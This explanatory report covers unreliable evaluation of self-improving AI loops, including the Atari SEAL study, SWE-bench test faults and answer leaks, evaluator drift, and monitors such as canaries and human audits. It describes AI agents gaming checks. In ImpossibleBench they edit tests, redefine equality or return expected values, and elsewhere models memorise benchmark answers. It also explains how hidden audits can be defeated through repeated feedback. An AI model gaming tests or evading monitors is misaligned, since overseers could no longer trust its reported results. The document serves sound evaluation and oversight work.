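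*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) examines a situation closer to a self-improving loop, in which a model tests its own faulty code. Tests the model wrote after the code, in the same session, detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests it wrote in a fresh session from the task description alone. Both figures are low partly because the researchers excluded faults that were easy to expose.

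Neither the number of tests nor the amount of code they ran explained the difference. Tests written from the description often triggered the faulty behaviour less than tests written after the code did, but they detected more faults. This suggests that the tests written after the code reached the fault but checked for the wrong result. Writing the tests first, from the specification and in a separate session, is therefore a precaution that takes little effort. It still leaves three quarters of these faults undetected, and the same model may misread the specification in the same way when writing the tests and the code.

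### Five Atari games

In these studies, the tests were written for fixed pieces of code. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the code and the tests change together. Seven language models each wrote a program that plays an Atari game, called a policy, and tests for it. Each run began with a weak policy and lasted ten rounds, and in every round the model could edit both the policy and its tests.

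The tests returned a self-score from 0 to 1, which the model could see. Guo and colleagues also measured each final policy's true game score in a hidden evaluation of thirty complete games. These games behaved slightly differently from those the model knew. For example, a game might repeat the previous move instead of making the new one.

| Game | Random play | True scores of the seven final policies | Policies worse than random | Self-scores |
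|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 0.0 to 19.1 | 1 | 0.77 to 1.00 |
| Pong | −20.7 | −21.0 to −16.2 | 6 | 0.83 to 1.00 |
| Space Invaders | 148.0 | 0.0 to 310.0 | 3 | 0.86 to 1.00 |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 0.0 to 110.0 | 3 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 180.0 to 1,572.3 | 2 | 0.81 to 1.00 |

All 35 final self-scores were at least 0.70, but 15 of the 35 results were worse than random play. That count slightly overstates the failure, because six of the 15 are Pong results of −21.0, the lowest possible score and only 0.3 points below random play. The other nine include GPT-5.5's score of zero on Seaquest, where its self-score was 1.00.

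The results show that a useless policy can have a high self-score, but they don't show how much of the problem comes from the model writing its own tests. The study had no comparison in which an outsider wrote visible tests for the ordinary version of each game, and such tests might also have missed the change in the hidden version. Readers also can't work out the size of the gap between score and quality from the table, because a self-score of 0.9 doesn't correspond to any particular number of points in a game.

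### Never finding a good policy, and losing one

Guo and colleagues distinguish two failures that end with the same high self-score. In the first, the model never finds a good policy, and its tests stop detecting that anything is missing. Most of the Pong runs ended this way. In the second, the model finds a good policy and then overwrites it with a worse one that still passes its tests.

One Breakout run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash shows the second failure. The true score reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while the self-test pass rate stayed close to 100%. An operator who saw only the pass rate would have had no reason to return to an earlier, better version.

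The two failures need different remedies. A gate can stop a pipeline from discarding a good version. A pipeline that has never produced a good version needs better proposals or more informative feedback instead.

### A limit on what visible evidence can settle

A gate might use more than the self-score, such as the model's explanation, the test code and the history of edits. Guo and colleagues state a limit that applies however the gate combines such evidence. Let α be the chance of rejecting a candidate that is no worse than the incumbent, and β the chance of accepting one that is worse. Then

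α + β ≥ 1 − TV

Here TV is the total variation distance between the evidence produced by harmless candidates and by harmful ones. It is the largest difference between the two groups in the probability of any event the gate could observe. A distance of 0 means the two groups look identical, and 1 means the evidence can separate them perfectly.

Suppose a gate sees only whether a candidate passes all its self-written tests, and 95% of harmless candidates and 85% of harmful ones pass. The distance is then 0.10, so the gate's two error rates, the share of harmless candidates it rejects and the share of harmful ones it accepts, must add up to at least 90%. If the gate accepts every candidate that passes and rejects the rest, the rates are 5% and 85%. Rejecting everything lowers the second rate to 0% but raises the first to 100%. Under any rule, at least one of the two rates is 45% or more.

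A gate accepts harmless candidates with probability 1 − α and harmful ones with probability β. Because acceptance depends only on the evidence, these probabilities differ by at most TV. Hence 1 − α − β ≤ TV, which rearranges to the limit.

An outside check helps if it separates harmless candidates from harmful ones better than the system's own tests do. For example, a gate that uses only a hidden test might reject 10% of harmless candidates and accept 20% of harmful ones.

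The limit doesn't establish how large the distance is in a real pipeline, and a gate can still be reliable if its self-written tests distinguish good changes from bad ones. In the worst case, the evidence carries no information, as Wang and Qi (2026) found in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* for a gate on their own company's platform. A language model was supposed to give a lower score to training data dominated by a few tasks, but it returned exactly 0.250 in all forty runs, whatever the imbalance, and the program reported no error.

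### SEAL, step by step

The remedy that Guo and colleagues propose is the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop (SEAL). "Exogenous" means that the deciding evidence comes from outside the agent. The agent still writes tests and uses them for debugging, but they no longer decide what the pipeline keeps. In each round, the surrounding software does the following:

1. Check that the candidate policy and its tests are valid, and reject them if they aren't.
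2. Run the candidate's own tests and log the self-score.
3. Score the incumbent and the candidate on a hidden audit. Its cases stay fixed, and they differ from the training cases, the self-written tests and the final evaluation.
4. Accept the candidate unless its audit score is clearly lower than the incumbent's.
5. If the audit rejects the candidate, keep the old policy and the old tests together.
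6. Tell the agent only "accept" or "reject".

With b as the incumbent's audit score and c as the candidate's, the rule in step 4 is

accept if c ≥ b − max(δ, ρ·|b|)

where δ is a minimum tolerance in points and ρ is a tolerance as a fraction of the incumbent's score. The tolerance prevents small random differences from blocking harmless changes.

It also allows a slow decline. Suppose ρ is 10% and δ is half a point. A candidate scoring 12.6 can replace an incumbent scoring 14.0, and the next candidate needs only 11.3. Ten such steps would reduce the score to 4.9 without a rejection. An operator can prevent this by also comparing each candidate with the best version accepted so far.

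Step 5 keeps the existing tests as well as the policy because new tests written to suit a rejected policy could misjudge the one that stays. The step also depends on having a stored copy to restore. Wang and Qi tested this kind of rollback on airline customer-service agents. Restoring a saved prompt returned the agent to its old behaviour, within the normal variation between runs. When the system generated a new edit to reverse the change, the share of tasks with the original outcome was 16 percentage points lower than normal variation would explain. Even a perfect rollback can't undo what has already happened to customers. The changes in the study altered the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation while they were live. SEAL avoids this problem by auditing a candidate before deployment.

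### How much the hidden audit adds

Guo and colleagues compared SEAL with weaker protections on Breakout, using six models and three runs of each. One rule allowed the agent to make its tests stricter but never easier. Another required each candidate to beat a trivial policy. Under each of these rules, four of the six models finished with lower average scores than with no protection.

Both rules have obvious loopholes. An agent can add demanding tests for situations that rarely matter, and a policy can get much worse and still beat a trivial one. The first rule may also keep in place a test that counts a mistake as correct, because removing that test would count as making the tests easier.

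SEAL raised the average score of all six models. To test whether secrecy mattered, the researchers also ran a version that revealed the audit's numerical scores after a rejection. Five models scored lower with that version, and one scored the same. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro dropped the most, from 35.1 to 12.7.

A revealed score gives the agent a new target, so a loss is plausible, but the size of Doubao's loss is unreliable. The best and worst of its three SEAL runs were 52 points apart. The worst can't have scored more than about 18, and at least one run with revealed scores reached that level. Across the six models, revealing the scores lowered the average from 21.5 to 15.4, and Doubao accounts for about three fifths of the drop. The consistent direction across models is better evidence of a loss than Doubao's result.

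Another comparison matters more for the paper's main claim, that reliable self-improvement needs at least one acceptance signal outside the agent's control. One of the protections, a self-test gate with rollback, used the agent's own tests to accept or reject each candidate and kept the old version after a rejection. The main experiment didn't give every method the same number of proposals, so the researchers ran a smaller experiment with equal numbers. The table shows average Breakout scores for the four models tested in both experiments.

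| Gate | Main experiment | Equal numbers of proposals |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| Self-test gate with rollback | 10.1 | 13.9 |
| SEAL | 18.3 | 15.4 |

With equal numbers of proposals, SEAL scored 7.7 points higher than no protection, and the self-test gate scored 6.2 points higher without any hidden audit. The best policies found under all three methods were of similar quality, with average peak scores between about 14 and 16. The unprotected agents then lost 6.9 points on average, while agents under the other two methods lost half a point or less. Rollback therefore appears to account for most of the gain, even when unreliable tests trigger it.

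The self-test gate's results differed between the two experiments. With the gate, GPT-5.5 scored 7.2 in the main experiment and 19.9 in the smaller one, while MiniMax-M2.7 scored 12.8 in the main experiment and 1.6 in the smaller one. The paper gives no spread for the smaller experiment, so readers can't tell whether SEAL's remaining advantage of 1.5 points is real. For one of the four models, the self-test gate scored slightly higher than SEAL.

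The evidence for keeping old versions and rolling back is stronger than the evidence that an outside signal is necessary. A hidden audit is still a sensible addition, because a self-test gate can fail completely when the tests contain the same mistake as the policy. In the smaller experiment, MiniMax's self-test gate rejected no proposals.

On three other games, the paper reports that SEAL did better than no protection in 9 of 12 comparisons, tied in two and did worse in one. One of the nine is doubtful because GPT-5.5 averaged 801 on Ms. Pac-Man with SEAL, but the paper gives its unprotected average as 779 in one table and 879 in another. Both ties are Pong runs that stayed at −21 with and without the audit, as one would expect if the agent never found a policy worth protecting.

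### When the same hidden audit decides again and again

A hidden audit is still a proxy score. In a longer SEAL run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the second accepted policy raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2, but the true score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. SEAL then rejected all 19 later candidates, whose audit scores were between 5.7 and 8.0. The gate kept out much worse policies, but it had already replaced the better of its two accepted policies. The audit contained a limited number of cases and ranked these two policies in the wrong order, even though nobody had leaked or attacked it.

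Moser and colleagues prove that no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and nothing else across all possible programs, even if the gate is kept secret. SEAL has the narrower goal of blocking clear regressions on one task.

Lu, who discusses the Atari study, points out that reusing a hidden audit on many proposals requires an argument that its verdicts remain valid as the proposals adapt to them. He also notes that passing a gate with a tolerance doesn't prove steady improvement in real use.

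Lu gives an example in which one-bit answers are enough to defeat a hidden test. The test contains one of N possible tasks, and each candidate can solve only one task. With N = 20, the first candidate has a 5% chance of passing. If the gate rejects the first 15, only five tasks remain possible, so the next candidate has a 20% chance. After 19 rejections, the last candidate is certain to pass, although it is no better than the others.

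Short runs reveal little about the hidden cases because, as with the Ladder, few sequences of answers are possible. Ten accept-or-reject answers allow at most 1,024 sequences, and each further answer doubles that limit. An operator should therefore decide in advance how many proposals to test against one set of hidden cases before replacing it.

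## Checks that go out of date

A set of hidden cases can become less useful for reasons other than overuse. A stale check still runs and produces results, but they no longer separate good versions from bad ones. Operators can easily miss this because nothing crashes and the score usually looks fine. Staleness has four common causes, and each needs a different repair.

| Cause | At the support desk | Repair |
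|---|---|---|
| Every version passes | All recent prompts sort 95 of the 100 messages correctly | Add harder cases |
| The cases or answers have leaked | The sorting model saw the messages and their categories in training | Write new cases and keep them private |
| The world or the product has changed | The company now sells subscriptions, which none of the stored messages mention | Update the cases and answers |
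| The check no longer examines the current version | The script reports last week's saved score, or tests a prompt file that the desk has stopped using | Run the check on the version in use |

A change in the product can make a check reward the wrong behaviour. If the desk moves refunds from the billing team to the returns team, a check against the stored categories marks the new, correct sorting as an error, and the gate favours prompts that follow the old policy. The harm from a saved result is harder to notice, because a score that the pipeline never recomputes cannot fall, however bad a change is.

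### Five cases that decide the ranking

Suppose every version that the desk is considering passes the same 95 of its 100 messages, so the ranking depends only on the other five. Version A has a 40% chance of passing each of the five, and version B has a 60% chance, independently. Their expected scores are 97 and 98. In a single run, B scores higher 63% of the time, the two tie 20% of the time, and A scores higher 17% of the time. If the versions had these same pass rates on all 100 messages, B would score higher more than 99% of the time.

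One lucky pass can decide a close comparison. If the two versions were equally good, each with an even chance of passing on each of the five messages, the candidate would still outscore the incumbent 38% of the time, and a gate that accepts any higher score would replace the incumbent with a version that is no better.

The desk should keep the 95 easy messages, because a bad rewrite could still break them, but it should report them separately. "Three of five against two of five" represents the evidence more fairly than "98% against 97%".

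A score can reach its maximum without the work being excellent. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which an AI writer drafted scientific papers and a fixed AI reviewer accepted or rejected them. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 validation papers, a far higher share than human reviewers had accepted in the study's reference data. The reviewer could no longer distinguish a better writer from a worse one.

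### SWE-bench and its replacements

SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, appeared in 2023. Each problem comes from a fault that developers of an open-source Python project reported and fixed. A model receives the fault report and the code from before the fix. Its repair must pass hidden tests, some taken from the developers' fix and others that check that existing behaviour still works.

Some of those tests rejected correct repairs. In August 2024, OpenAI announced a cleaner version of the benchmark in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*. Three experts had independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

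By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tests were responsible, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in their tests or descriptions:

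- In 35.5%, the tests demanded particular implementation details. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned. A correct repair that used another name failed before the tests had examined what it did.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description left out. One description explained a single fault, but the tests came from a fix for three.
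- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

These faults made the benchmark less informative as models improved, even though nobody had changed a test. The 59.4% amounts to about 82 problems. When a model passes half of the 500, those 82 can account for at most a third of its 250 failures. At 80.9% it fails only about 96 problems, and the same 82 could account for up to 85% of them.

The answers had also leaked. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. In its recorded reasoning, the model described that parameter as part of a later release of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three reproduced original repairs or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. GPT-5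 had access to the real repairs and could have given hints, so another model checked the strongest cases for hints.

OpenAI concluded that improvements on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real software work. That is a fair reason to ignore small differences between top scores, since the 31 suspicious passes alone are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month gain. But OpenAI gives examples of leaks without counting them, and it demonstrates the role of memory in only one of the 31 passes. The audit doesn't rule out that a model scoring 80% is better at programming than one scoring 30%.

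OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which publishes model rankings, had already dropped the benchmark. Artificial Analysis had found that some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories. This kind of leak comes from the test environment, so it can happen even if the training data is clean.

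### What the two audits can support

Neither audit used a random sample.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 (public part only) |
| Tasks reviewed closely | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 that an automated filter flagged |
| Tasks judged faulty | About 82 | 200 by AI agents and a researcher; 249 by engineers |
| Faulty share of reviewed tasks | 59.4% | 70% to 87% |
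| Faulty share of the whole set | At least 16.4% | 27.4% to 34.1% |

The 59.4% figure applies to the audited sample of o3's failures, not to all of SWE-bench Verified. Tests that reject correct work make models fail, so a sample of failures contains a higher share of them than the full set does. The sample could also miss tests that accept incomplete repairs, because o3 would probably have passed them, leaving those problems among the 362 that nobody audited.

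The 30% figure for SWE-bench Pro covers the full public set, because the filter screened all 731 tasks. But it counts none of the 445 unflagged tasks as faulty, so any faulty task among them would raise it. The two counts aren't fully independent, because engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming their own judgement of each task.

Models can still pass some of the broken tasks. The best model scored 80.3%, so even if it passed every sound task, it must also have passed at least a third of the 30% that are broken. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete work. Engineers identified this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%. On other tasks, a model may have guessed or remembered a requirement that the description left out. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one person's audit of the whole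 set, which found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable. This is compatible with OpenAI's higher figure, because the audit's figure leaves out tasks that are too easy to pass.

### Rules that fall out of step

A pipeline's own rules can go out of date when it stores them in two places. In PROCTOR, the two versions had different limits on both edits and examples. Wahi's instructions allowed four edits per change, but the gate allowed only two.

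These mismatches did little harm because the gate was stricter than the instructions. A mismatch would be harder to notice if the gate were looser. For example, if the instructions allowed one example and the gate allowed three, an optimiser could include two or three without triggering a rejection.

Prompts can also stop matching the setup they run in. In Wahi's run without tools, a prompt told the model to open a file, which caused timeouts. He first added a polite note at the end telling the model not to use tools, but the model kept following the earlier command. The timeouts stopped only when he put the new instruction at the top of that section of the prompt and said it took priority.

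A list of forbidden phrases ages in a similar way. Wahi acknowledges that a draft can get past PROCTOR's scan for file and command instructions by using words that aren't on the list. If the optimiser's style changes, perhaps after a model upgrade, the scan may catch fewer violations, and the lower count would look like better behaviour.

### An evaluator that changes with the system

A fixed check goes stale, but a changing one makes scores from different dates hard to compare. As Iacob and colleagues write, "Let the target wander and 'improvement' stops meaning anything." Their Red Queen Gödel Machine handles this by improving the evaluators (AI graders and reviewers) alongside the agents, while restricting when an evaluator may change:

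1. Freeze the evaluator for a stretch of the run, called an epoch. Every agent scored during that epoch faces the same standard.
2. Develop new evaluators in the meantime, and test them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers. For paper reviewing, the anchor consists of papers that people accepted or rejected.
3. At the end of the epoch, replace the evaluator only if a challenger does better on the anchor. A tie keeps the incumbent.
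4. After a replacement, erase every score that depended on the old evaluator. Keep the agents' outputs, so that the new evaluator can score them if the search returns to those agents.

Step 3 uses a cautious estimate of an evaluator's accuracy, the 5th percentile of the distribution Beta(1 + s, 1 + f), where s is the number of correct verdicts and f the number of wrong ones. An evaluator that is right on 9 of 10 examples gets 0.64, while one that is right on 80 of 100 gets 0.73. The second scores higher despite its lower raw accuracy because it was tested on more examples.

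The erasure in step 4 was essential. When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores, the ranking of agents hardly changed after an evaluator was replaced, with a rank correlation of at least 0.90 between the old and new orders. Scores from earlier evaluators were still guiding the search.

Records must be re-scored after their scores are erased, so the system considers replacements only after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. With a budget of 12,288 evaluations, this limits the work to 24,576 re-scorings. Re-scoring everything after each evaluation could require about 75 million.

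The largest reported gain was in paper writing. At similar cost, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of papers from the new system's writer, compared with 21.8% from a writer developed under a fixed reviewer. A longer search raised the new system's figure to 40.5%. One reviewer came from the new system, but excluding it still left the longer search ahead, 43.7% to 25.7%. No person assessed the papers, and the four reviewers accepted 5%, 31%, 40% and 86% of the longer search's papers. The writer became better at satisfying AI reviewers, including some it hadn't trained against, but these results don't establish that its papers were scientifically better.

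On 100 new papers, the best reviewer from the baseline search agreed with human decisions 88% of the time, compared with 84% for the changing system's best reviewer and 80% for a stricter one that the system adopted later. The baseline reviewer accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human ones. To try to correct this bias, Iacob and colleagues rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting stricter reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and 29–31% of AI-written ones. Equal rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, and the study has no human judgements that could establish this.

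Adding a code reviewer that changed over time helped only slightly where an ordinary test suite already existed. On one coding benchmark, the new system solved 23 of 28 held-out tasks, compared with 21 for the baseline. On another, it solved 119 of 166, compared with 116. In mathematics, its best grader matched human grades 67.3% of the time. Two controls that never replaced their evaluator reached 56.0% and 65.7%, with overlapping margins of error.

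The anchor is a fixed check, so it too can go out of date. Iacob and colleagues warn that a weak or biased anchor lets evaluators drift, and that a good one limits them to what it can already measure. The system uses the same anchor at every checkpoint, so an operator eventually has to replace it, which again makes old scores hard to compare with new ones.

### Bridging from an old check to a new one

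The usual solution is to run both checks on the same versions before retiring the old one. Suppose the support desk replaces its hundred messages with a harder set just as it adopts version 13 of its prompt. The dashboard shows 96 for version 12 and 74 for version 13, an apparent loss of 22 points. The desk then runs three versions on both sets:

| Version | Old messages | New messages |
|---|---|---|
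| 5 | 80 | 41 |
| 12 | 96 | 68 |
| 13 | 97 | 74 |

Version 12 loses 28 points when the messages change, and version 13 scores 6 points higher than version 12 on the new set. The score therefore drops by 22 points even though the prompt has improved.

The desk can't convert other old scores by subtracting 28, because the difference is 39 points for version 5 and 23 for version 13. Bridging only allows comparisons between versions that have run on the same check, so the sample should include some early versions and at least one that people know to be bad. If the new check ranks the bad version highly, it isn't ready. If the two checks disagree about two serious candidates, someone should read the cases that caused the disagreement before choosing either score.

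Comparing scores from an old check with scores from a new one requires old versions of the system that still run, or at least their stored outputs. Stored outputs are enough when only the grader changes, and the Red Queen system uses them to avoid repeating its agents' work. New test cases require running the old version again, which may be impossible if a provider has retired the underlying model.

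Teams that use someone else's check can also make their scores comparable with earlier ones by first reproducing a published result. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the Center for AI Safety reproduced OpenAI's published score for GPT-5.4 before reporting its own results on the benchmark. The Center also documented its hardware, because infrastructure can affect coding scores.

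### Expiry dates and version records

Two scores with the same benchmark name may come from different checks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the research organisation uses 484 of the 500 problems because the other 16 don't run reliably on its systems. The developers of GPT-5 used 477 problems, and those of Claude Sonnet 3.7 used 489. A model that solves 400 problems scores 80.0% on the full set, but 82.6% on Epoch AI's subset if none of those 400 are among the 16 excluded.

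Each score needs a record of the cases, reference answers, scoring code, environment and product version behind it. If a model does the grading, the record also needs that model's exact version. Iacob and colleagues note that a provider can update a model during a run, so a grader can change even when the operator has frozen everything else. Regrading a few stored outputs whose grades are already known would reveal some of these changes.

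The same record keeps the pipeline from accidentally reusing saved results. The pipeline can compute a fingerprint of everything in the record and reuse a score only if the fingerprint matches. If the prompt, a test or the grader has changed, the pipeline has to run the check again.

An expiry date forces someone to review a check that still appears to work. For the support desk, a check might expire after three months, or sooner if the company changes its refund policy, the answers leak, or every recent version passes 90 of the 100 messages. The reviewer can renew the check, repair it or replace it. Until then, the gate should treat the expired check as missing and keep the current version, because counting it as a pass would let through changes that the check no longer tests.

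## How to detect that a score has stopped measuring quality

An expiry date forces a review on a fixed day, but a score can stop tracking quality the day after. Operators therefore also need monitors, which are measurements that run alongside the loop and raise an alarm when this may have happened. Each monitor compares the score with something different, such as results on other cases, the score's own history or a person's judgement, so each misses different failures.

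### Held-out comparison

The most common monitor runs each version on a held-out set as well as on the training cases that the loop uses to improve it. PROCTOR's orchestrator splits the cases once at the start, with a similar share of passes in both parts, and reads only the total held-out pass rate. Wahi's rule raises a warning in round k if

training score(k) > training score(k − 1) and held-out score(k) ≤ held-out score(k − 1)

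Testing on held-out cases catches overfitting, such as a rule that fits only the training messages. Its reliability depends on the number of held-out cases. In Wahi's largest suite, the score rose 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. He considers such similar gains unlikely to be a coincidence, and says this is the only place where he would defend a claim that the improvement generalises.

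The evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look, because the gains amount to nine training cases and two held-out cases. Each of the 19 held-out cases counts for 5.3 points, so one more or one fewer pass would have made the held-out gain 15.8 or 5.3 points. If only two held-out results changed, both would be improvements one time in four by chance alone.

Small held-out sets also cause false alarms. Suppose a rewrite fixes 5% of all messages and breaks none. The chance that none of 19 held-out messages benefits is 38%, and the rule would then raise a warning about a real improvement. With four to eight cases, the size of most of Wahi's held-out sets, the chance is 66–81%. With 100, it is below 1%. Wahi treats the small sets as smoke alarms and uses no held-out set for suites with fewer than 20 cases.

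The rule also compares gains over only one round. If the training score rises by five points every round and the held-out score by one, the gap grows by four points a round without triggering a warning. An operator can avoid this by comparing the two scores' total gains since the start of the run.

*Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an alarm of this kind on loops modelled on *autoresearch*. The four tasks ranged from training a small language model to rewriting prompts. Every ten rounds, a program compared the gain in the loop's own score with the gain on an audit set that tested related skills. For example, when a loop trained a model on school mathematics, the audit set contained science questions and harder mathematics. If the gap between the two gains exceeded a threshold, the program restored the last version whose gap was within the threshold and sent the agent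 a standard notice with no scores. The researchers also used a third, blind set, which they scored once per run and which had no influence on the loop.

| Loop, after 300 rounds | Gain in its own score, relative to the plain loop | Share of that gain on the blind set |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 100% | 41% |
| Return the version with the best audit score | 91% | 57% |
| Restore an earlier version when the gap is too large | 95% | 62% |
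| Favour neglected kinds of change, with no audit | 99% | 67% |
| Restore earlier versions and favour neglected changes | 98% | 74% |

The alarm helped, but it worked best when combined with a change in how the loop searched. Some of the gain would be missing on the audit sets even without gaming, because a model that improves at one kind of question needn't improve equally at another. A control that picked edits at random from a fixed collection kept 74–81% of its gain on the audit sets, compared with 38–49% for the plain loop. But the control gained about half as much as the plain loop on the loop's own score, so it gives only a rough idea of how much gain would carry over without overfitting.

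He and colleagues set the threshold at the 80th percentile of the gaps in the first 30 rounds of the plain loop. With an audit every ten rounds, each run supplies only three readings. A loop that overfits from the beginning would also set the threshold too high.

A held-out set can also share the faults of the training set. Wahi's companion paper on reward hacking separates two kinds of independence. Testing new cases with the same grader reveals memorised answers but not the grader's general bias, while testing the same cases with a new grader reveals that bias but not memorisation. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that always chooses the most frequent answer to mathematics questions. This shortcut can work equally well on held-out cases, so the comparison doesn't expose it.

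A measure from outside the pipeline can reveal that a score has stopped tracking quality. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) describes an automated loop for training a 30-billion-parameter model, in which some changes raised the internal score to record highs but left the external score unchanged. The loop then began to try changes that might lower the internal score but improve the external one. Averages can still hide losses in particular groups. *PROXIMA* (2026), a method for checking proxy metrics in online experiments, treats it as an early warning when a proxy correlates strongly with its target overall but is unreliable in some groups.

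### Canary cases

A canary case has a reference answer that honest work would not produce, and an alarm goes off if the system gives that answer. The name comes from computer security, where a canary token might be a password that nobody has a reason to use, so any use of it reveals an intruder.

One of the 47 cases in Wahi's contract suite revealed by accident that answers had leaked. It required the model to report a full stop in a standard opening paragraph as a fatal violation, so a model without the leaked answers could be expected to pass at most 46 cases, or 97.9%. Runs that passed all 47 were therefore suspect.

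Wahi now recommends planting a canary in each suite and investigating any score of 100%. Investigating any canary pass would be safer, because a system that copied only some of the answers could pass the canary and score only 90%.

Using more canaries helps if a system copies answers haphazardly. A system that copies the answers to a random 30% of cases has a 30% chance of passing a single canary and an 83% chance of passing at least one of five. More canaries don't help if the system copies only plausible answers or deliberately fails any case that looks like a trap. Wahi hasn't observed this but acknowledges that it could happen.

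A random string is less likely than an odd reference answer to appear in an agent's output by coincidence. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) recommends hiding such strings in every source that an agent might read to cheat. In their website experiment, Park and Choi kept a secret string beside the simulator that the agent wasn't supposed to reach. They searched the agent's output and files for the string in every round and would have stopped the experiment if it had appeared, but it never did. Such a search can miss an agent that reads the protected material without repeating the string.

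Other canaries detect whether an agent will exploit faulty tests. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives agents programming tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so no correct program can pass. Some agents edited the tests. Others redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded, counted how often the test had called their code, or recognised the test and returned the value it expected. *EPISTEME* (2026), which uses 206 of these tasks, notes that the right response is to report the faulty test. A program can check for tampering and for code tailored to the test, so this canary doesn't need a model grader.

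A canary pass calls for investigation but doesn't prove deliberate cheating, because a bug that counts empty answers as correct would also cause one. Wahi advises reporting canary results separately from the quality score. Otherwise a candidate that passes the canary gains a point, and the gate rewards the behaviour the canary is supposed to detect.

Operators can also test the grader with work they know to be bad. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, tested its grader with 20 dishonest submissions, including renamed tests and code aimed at the grader, and all scored zero. Five unusual but legitimate submissions correctly scored one, so the defences didn't block those kinds of honest work. A later search of 26,355 agent runs, using 14 kinds of detector and a judged sample, confirmed no case of an agent defeating the grader. According to the paper, no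 test of this kind can stop a program from recognising particular inputs and treating them differently.

### Unusual jumps and odd distributions

A jump alarm compares the latest gain with earlier ones. In round 30 of Oak's tennis loop, the score rose by 0.0212. That was 15 times the early-phase average of 0.0014 per successful round, and more than the total gain over the first eleven rounds.

Oak treated that jump as the warning, but a stricter limit of five times the average early gain, or 0.0070, would have stopped the loop sooner. An alarm at that limit would have gone off by round 22, when the agent added specialists for named tournaments and gained 0.0091. The largest early gain, 0.0055, would not have set it off.

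Jump alarms catch sudden leaks, broken scoring code and newly discovered exploits, but they miss gradual overfitting. In rounds 16 to 21, the agents were already fitting narrow groups of test matches, but the average successful gain was only about 0.0016. Real breakthroughs can also set off the alarm, so someone should inspect the change before rejecting it.

A distribution alarm checks the outputs instead of the score. Besides rejecting predictions very close to 0 or 1, Oak's gate now requires the average predicted probability to be between 0.35 and 0.65 and the standard deviation to exceed 0.05. The last limit catches a model that gives nearly the same answer every time. The same limit on a grader's ratings would have exposed the broken prompt in Wahi's code-quality loop, where every rating became a 3.

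Oak admits that a clever exploit could stay within these limits. Suppose a pipeline moves the chance of winning from 50% to 88% in half of a set of even matches and to 12% in the other half. The average is still 50%, the standard deviation is 0.38, and no value is extreme, so all three checks pass. Comparing the new version's outputs with those of earlier versions would reveal the sharp increase in spread.

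A narrowing range of proposed changes can also be a warning sign. He and colleagues sorted accepted edits into nine kinds, such as changes to the learning rate. In one task, the wording of the edits stayed almost equally varied over 300 rounds, but the variety of kinds fell from the equivalent of 5.8 equally common kinds in round 30 to 3.3 in round 300. Meanwhile, the gap between the loop's own gain and the audited gain widened. An alarm based on wording would have missed this. A narrower search isn't always a fault, since the loop may have found a kind of change that works, so this alarm is best used to decide when to run a more demanding check.

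### Random human audits

In a random audit, people judge a sample of the current version's outputs without seeing the proxy score. Audits can catch faults that every automatic grader shares, if the reviewers have enough information to recognise them.

The useful sample size depends on the question. If a fraction p of outputs is faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs contain no faults is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a fault rate of 5%, 60 clean outputs in a row would happen only 4.6% of the time. The 95% upper limit is the fault rate at which that chance is exactly 5%:

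1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

A team that finds no faults in 60 samples can be reasonably confident that the fault rate is below about 5%, but not that it is zero. With no faults in n samples, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, so a limit of 1% takes about 300 clean samples. One fault among 60 raises the limit to 7.7%.

Small audits can miss rare but serious faults. If one output in 200 leaks a customer's data, a sample of 60 has only a 26% chance of including a leak. The operator would need a targeted search as well as a random audit.

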